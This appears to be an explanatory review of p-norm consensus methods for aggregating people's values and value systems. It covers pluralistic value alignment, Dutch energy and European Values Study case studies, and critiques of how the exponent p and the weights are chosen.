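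Another difficulty with the Rawlsian reading is that the person furthest from the consensus need not be the worst off. At p = infinity, a rich resident with extreme views gets as much protection as a poor one. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, recommend p = infinity for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, where a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. This would help people with restricted mobility if their answers were the furthest from the consensus, but it would help residents who objected to any spending just as much if theirs were the furthest.

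It is also unclear whose gap the Rawlsian rule should limit. The paper's distance formula takes the largest gap on any single comparison, while its goal-programming version adds up each person's gaps and limits the largest personal total. Suppose Ana has a gap of 4 on one comparison and none on the other 19, while Luis has a gap of 3 on all 20. Ana is worst off under the distance formula, with 4 against 3, but Luis is worst off by personal totals, with 60 against 4. Personal totals seem closer to Rawls, but the Lycksele results use single gaps.

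*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) avoids this ambiguity by using two exponents, one to combine the gaps within each person's answers and another to combine the results across people.

*From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) treats similar deviations as the effort each decision-maker must make to reach a consensus. Minimising the total keeps the overall effort low, and minimising the largest deviation shares it more evenly. This more modest reading of the formula doesn't depend on a theory of welfare. González-Pachón and Romero's earlier terms, majorities and minorities, also describe the mathematics better than Bentham's name does, since p = 1 picks the median answer and mostly ignores how far away the others are.

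### Who chooses p and the weights

Salas-Molina and colleagues accept that the choice of p is open to debate. They found values other than 1, 2 and infinity hard to interpret, and warn that their conclusions come from a single data set. Even p = 2 is harder to interpret than they suggest. It minimises the average squared gap, whereas they say it makes the gaps as homogeneous as possible. In the example with answers 0, 1 and 10, the gaps are much more even at p = infinity than at p = 2.

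They consider weights easier to assign, because a weight can represent social influence. But weighting people by their influence makes the consensus reproduce existing differences in power, which is hard to reconcile with either Bentham or Rawls. They do not specify who should set the weights.

Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest p = 1 when participation is high and representative, and an intermediate value when poorer residents are under-represented, though they admit that "Finding p is hard". An intermediate p seems a poor remedy for low turnout. It gives more influence to unusual answers, which may not come from poorer residents, and it can't count people who never answered. Giving larger weights to the poorer residents who did take part would be more direct.

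Noothigattu and colleagues propose choosing the exponents by testing them against requirements that any fair method should meet. They studied how to combine the views of peer reviewers and set three requirements. If all the reviewers agree on a paper, the result must match their view. A paper with better recommendations must not score lower. No reviewer should be able to pull the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. Only p = 1 for both exponents meets all three requirements.

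The proof is about peer review, so it doesn't settle the matter for forests or public policy. The first requirement still matters for Lycksele, because a p = infinity consensus can differ from a unanimous answer. Someone who cares more about protecting outliers than preventing exaggeration could reasonably reject the third requirement.

In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri object that existing methods let the system's designer choose the principle. They instead derive p from people's own preferences between utilitarianism and egalitarianism. They tested this by treating countries in the European Social Survey as individuals and comparing five methods, including the 2023 method, on answers about tradition, pleasure and an EU-wide benefit scheme.

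They report that the 2023 method did best on residuals. When each country voted for the consensus closest to its own position, however, that method won only one vote out of 23, while their own won ten. These results are compatible, because a consensus can be fairly close to everyone and still be almost nobody's favourite. The median residuals are harder to reconcile. They were 0.076 for the 2023 method and 0.651 for a fixed p of 10, although both produced the same consensus to two decimal places. The test is therefore weak evidence for or against either method.

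Asking the group doesn't remove the designer's influence either. Trevorrow and Ajmeri had to combine people's views about p, which itself requires a p. They tried many values and chose the result closest to the average. They also had to decide which survey question revealed a preference for equality, and used one about differences in living standards. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are hard to see.

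## Combining people's value systems for AI and policy decisions

The same consensus method can combine judgements about moral values. Salas-Molina joined this work after it had begun. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), by Lera-Leri, Bistaffa, Rodríguez-Aguilar and two others, had already defined value systems mathematically, recast their aggregation as a norm approximation problem and tried it on survey data from 34 countries.

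He co-authored the 2024 extension, in which Lera-Leri and colleagues added a second case study and measured how the choice of p affects individuals. The article's contribution statement credits him with methodology and with reviewing and editing the text. Seven of the eight authors have a methodology credit, so it is unclear which part of the method was his. Others are credited with the original concept, the software and the data.

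### Pluralistic value alignment

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Most earlier research assumed the system would follow a single set of values, belonging to one person or a whole society. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, following Rawls, argued in 2020 that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about values. Pluralistic value alignment is the problem of designing an AI system for a group of such people. Lera-Leri and colleagues try to solve this problem by computing one consensus value system for the group.

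They define a value system as having four parts:

1. the values relevant to a decision, such as cost-effectiveness and protecting nature
2. the available alternatives, such as a list of energy policies
3. a person's view of how far each alternative promotes or harms each value
4. the person's priorities among the values.

Two people can share a value but disagree about what it requires. Western mourners show respect at funerals by wearing black, while mourners in some Asian cultures wear white. Priorities also depend on the situation. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may put safety first in a pandemic.

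### From policy choices to a ranking of values

The first case study uses a 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. Lera-Leri and colleagues inferred values from these answers using a method from *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022).

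The method starts with a shared table that links policies to values, then corrects it for each person. For example, the starting table links energy storage to cost-effectiveness but not to cooperation. If a resident supports storage for the sake of cooperation, the method adds the link to cooperation and removes the one to cost-effectiveness.

A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the policies linked to it. In the article's example, a resident gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points:

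| Value | Linked policies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 30 + 40 + 10 + 20 + 0 = 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 30 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 90 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 30 + 40 + 10 = 80 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 30 + 40 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 80 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 + 40 + 0 = 70 |

Leadership and cooperation tie. If the resident's written motivations mention cooperation but never leadership, cooperation takes third place.

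The starting table links cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so before any corrections cost-effectiveness scores 100 no matter how a person divides the points. This may explain some of its lead in the results below.

### Aggregating in two steps

Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that everyone considers the same values and alternatives. They first compute a consensus on how the alternatives relate to the values, then a consensus on priorities, each time minimising the p-distance between the consensus and individual views. Unlike in the 2023 consensus paper, they apply each person's weight after raising the gap to the power p, so a weight of 3 has the same effect as three people with identical views at any finite p.

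At p = 2 the consensus is the weighted mean. If one country has a weight of 3 and answers 0.2, and another has a weight of 1 and answers 0.6, the consensus is (3 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.3. Weights matter less as p rises, and at p = infinity they have no effect, so the consensus is 0.4, halfway between the two answers.

### The Dutch energy consultation

Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregated 795 residents' value systems with equal weights. The table shows the consensus position of each value, where 1 is the highest priority:

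| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = infinity, every value ties at 3, the midpoint of the ranking, presumably because for each value at least one resident ranked it first and another ranked it last.

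The consensus on how policies relate to values is even less informative at p = 1 and p = infinity. At p = 2, each entry is the share of residents who made that link. For example, 45.2% linked leadership to the policy of letting the municipality take charge, and 39.6% linked self-determination to letting residents generate their own energy. Fewer than half of the residents made any given link, so at p = 1 every entry is 0. At p = infinity every entry is 0.5, because each link was made by at least one resident but not by all.

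Both of these tables treat all six policies alike, so a system that used either one to score the policies could not choose between them, however it ranked the values. This is a serious limitation because p = 1 and p = infinity are the settings with the clearest ethical interpretations.

The meaning of the zeros is also unclear. The shares at p = 2 imply that an average resident's table had fewer than three links out of a possible 30, compared with 20 in the worked example. Residents had to explain only the policies to which they gave points, so a zero may just mean that a resident didn't mention a value.

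### The European Values Study

The second case study treats 34 European countries as individuals and considers two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's priority for religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important in their lives, which ranges from 22% in the Czech Republic to 94% in Georgia. To represent the link between values and actions, the researchers used the average views of religious and non-religious people on divorce and on same-sex couples as parents, scored from −1 to 1.

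The table shows the consensus priority for religiosity. Above 0.5, it comes before permissiveness.

| p | Equal weight for each country | Weight by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, large and less religious ones such as Germany, France and Britain make permissiveness rank first at p = 1 and p = 2. By p = 3 their influence has shrunk enough for religiosity to rank first. At p = infinity only the Czech Republic and Georgia affect the result, and 0.58 is the midpoint between their values.

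The choice of weights also changes the judgement on same-sex parenthood. With equal weights, the judgement is negative at every p reported. With population weights and p = 1, it is positive, though only barely among religious people (0.007).

The equal-weight result at p = 1 is a tie. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' 2022 country figures, 17 countries are at 0.48 or below and 17 are at 0.51 or above. Any value from 0.48 to 0.51 gives the same total distance, so the solver could just as well have ranked permissiveness first. Ties also affect p = infinity, as they did in the Lycksele test. For non-religious people's view of divorce, the 2022 paper gives a consensus of 0.234 and the 2024 article gives 0.159, and both are optimal.

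The survey answers are also a weak measure of how people interpret values. Religious Icelanders are fairly accepting of divorce, so the model records divorce as promoting religiosity in Iceland, but they may just think divorce is sometimes necessary. Both papers describe the European study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about European values.

### What it costs to include the minority

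Lera-Leri and colleagues used residuals to measure the trade-off. For the Dutch rankings, moving from p = 1 to p = infinity cut the largest residual from 3 to 2 and raised the mean by up to 8%. For the links between policies and values, it cut the largest residual from 1 to 0.5 but raised the mean from near zero to 0.5. They describe this as a sevenfold rise, but the shares in their table imply about 5.4 times. The mean rose this much because most residents had 0 for most links, and a consensus of 0.5 is further from all of them.

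The European results changed in the same direction with population weights. With equal weights, the 2022 country figures imply that the largest gap in priorities falls from 0.44 to 0.36, while the average gap rises by only about 3%. The majority's loss therefore depends heavily on the data.

They advise decision-makers to compute the consensus at many values of p before choosing one. This is to find the transition point, where the result is equally far from the p = 1 and p = infinity results, and the limit beyond which raising p makes almost no difference. In the Dutch data, the transition was near 3 for both steps, and the limits were 13 for priorities and 15 for links. In the European data, with population weights, the transitions were between 2 and 3, and the limits were 6 and 7.

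The transition can differ between the two steps. In the 2022 paper, p = 2.5 with population weights was closer to the egalitarian result for judgements about actions but slightly closer to the utilitarian one for priorities. A decision-maker who wants a consistent principle has to check both. These plots show what a choice of p does, but a consensus isn't fair just because it is halfway between two results, which for the Dutch links are a table of zeros and a table of halves.

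### One consensus or several

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, who work at Salas-Molina's university, object to computing one consensus for everybody. They quote Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, who wrote in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that people may be "naturally clustered around different consensuses". All seven of Salas-Molina's co-authors on the 2024 article co-wrote that work, so the objection comes partly from the people who developed the method.

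In the European data, the single consensus value for religious people's view of same-sex parenthood is −0.22 at p = 2. When Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues split the countries into two groups, the values were −0.62 and 0.11, so the single value describes neither group well.

In their method, each person has a limit on how far a shared value system may be from their own. The program links people whose views are within both of their limits. It then repeatedly moves each person's position towards those of their neighbours and back towards their original view, making and breaking links as it goes. Each group that remains connected ends up with one agreement. The number of groups depends on the limits, which the researchers set using the distances between pairs of participants:

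| Limit | Groups of Dutch residents | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

The Dutch rerun used 876 value systems from the same consultation rather than 795. With the strictest limit, most of the 45 groups were tiny, and many contained only one person.

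Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report much better individual utilities when people are split into groups than under a single consensus. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, since people are usually closer to the average of a small, similar group than to the average of everyone, and a separate group for each person would give perfect scores. They measure utility by squared gaps but compare their results only with the p = 1 and p = infinity consensuses. The p = 2 consensus, which minimises squared gaps, would have been a fairer comparison. The participants did not set their own limits, so it is unknown which agreements they would have accepted.

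One of their European findings looks like a labelling error. They write that the more religious group of countries is more favourable to both divorce and same-sex parenthood, but the 2022 country figures show the opposite.

Several consensuses are more informative than one, but they don't settle what to do. Among the eight Dutch groups, one put becoming a major energy supplier first and another put it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which works only if the groups live apart and the policy can vary locally. Otherwise, somebody still has to combine the groups. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a way to do this as future work: compute a consensus for each community, then aggregate the communities. They don't appear to have answered the 2026 paper directly, so this earlier proposal is the closest thing to a reply.

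### Conflicting interpretations and decisions

Abia Alonso and colleagues, including Marc Serramia, who also worked on the 2022 paper, raise a different problem in their 2025 guidance. They think aggregating people's interpretations of a value makes sense when the differences are small, but not when people hold opposite views.

*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives a longer version of the guidance, with the example of two people who both rank security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. If they score gun ownership at 1 and −1, the mean is 0. The consensus then ranks security first but is neutral about gun ownership, which is neither person's view. One remedy is to treat "public security" and "private security" as separate values before aggregating.

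Abia Alonso and colleagues also point out that a consensus on values doesn't guarantee a consensus on decisions. The two-step method can even reverse a unanimous decision. Suppose that one resident cares only about cost and another only about nature, and that they judge a proposed wind farm as follows:

| | Effect on cost | Effect on nature | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident who cares about cost | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
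| Resident who cares about nature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Consensus at p = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both residents oppose the wind farm, but the consensus supports it because averaging priorities separately from judgements gives weight to each resident's opinion about a value that the resident doesn't care about.

The guidance therefore proposes "minimal decision divergence", which means choosing the value system whose decisions are closest to those that individuals' own value systems would produce. This seems the more important test for guiding an AI system or a budget, though the proposal is not yet a working method. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits implement it, but they limit differences between value systems rather than between decisions.

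Another criticism in the longer guidance is that nobody had studied the formal properties of the 2022 method. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues cited earlier work showing that this kind of distance can satisfy requirements such as treating all voters alike. Abia and colleagues accept this for special cases but argue that value systems need new requirements because they include interpretations as well as rankings.

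### Getting the data and choosing the principle

Few governments know how each citizen interprets each value, so some later work tries to learn value systems from choices instead of questionnaires. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) represents a person's value system as a weighted sum of how well an option serves each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers such priorities from observed behaviour. It assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value, which makes people easier to compare but leaves out the differences in interpretation that the 2024 method is meant to include.

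Both the 2022 and 2024 papers proposed letting individuals choose their own p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri's hierarchical method comes close to this, though everyone still ends up with the same p. They also tested the transition-point rule, which received seven countries' votes, while their own method received ten. The transition point was 2.2 and their method gave p = 2.5, but the two consensuses differed by no more than 0.01 on any entry.

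They then ran eight tests with artificial preferences about principles. The transition point won more votes in seven, and the hierarchical method won only when people's principles strongly supported their personal values. Asking people which principle they prefer may still be fairer, but these tests give little reason to expect it to produce a consensus closer to their values.

### Salas-Molina's statements on AI

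The 2024 article calls aggregating value systems "a fundamental step" towards AI systems that align with a group of people with different values, and presents the work as a contribution to trustworthy AI. Neither case study used the resulting consensus in an AI system, so there is no evidence yet of how such a system would behave.

These are joint statements by eight authors. Salas-Molina does not appear to have given his own views on AI alignment or AI risk in any interview, essay or talk, in English or Spanish, though his popular book about Alan Turing may touch on AI. His co-authors have gone further into the subject without him. IIIA-CSIC lists a 2026 paper by Bistaffa, López-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Aguilar and others on using reinforcement learning to give agents incentives to follow a value system.
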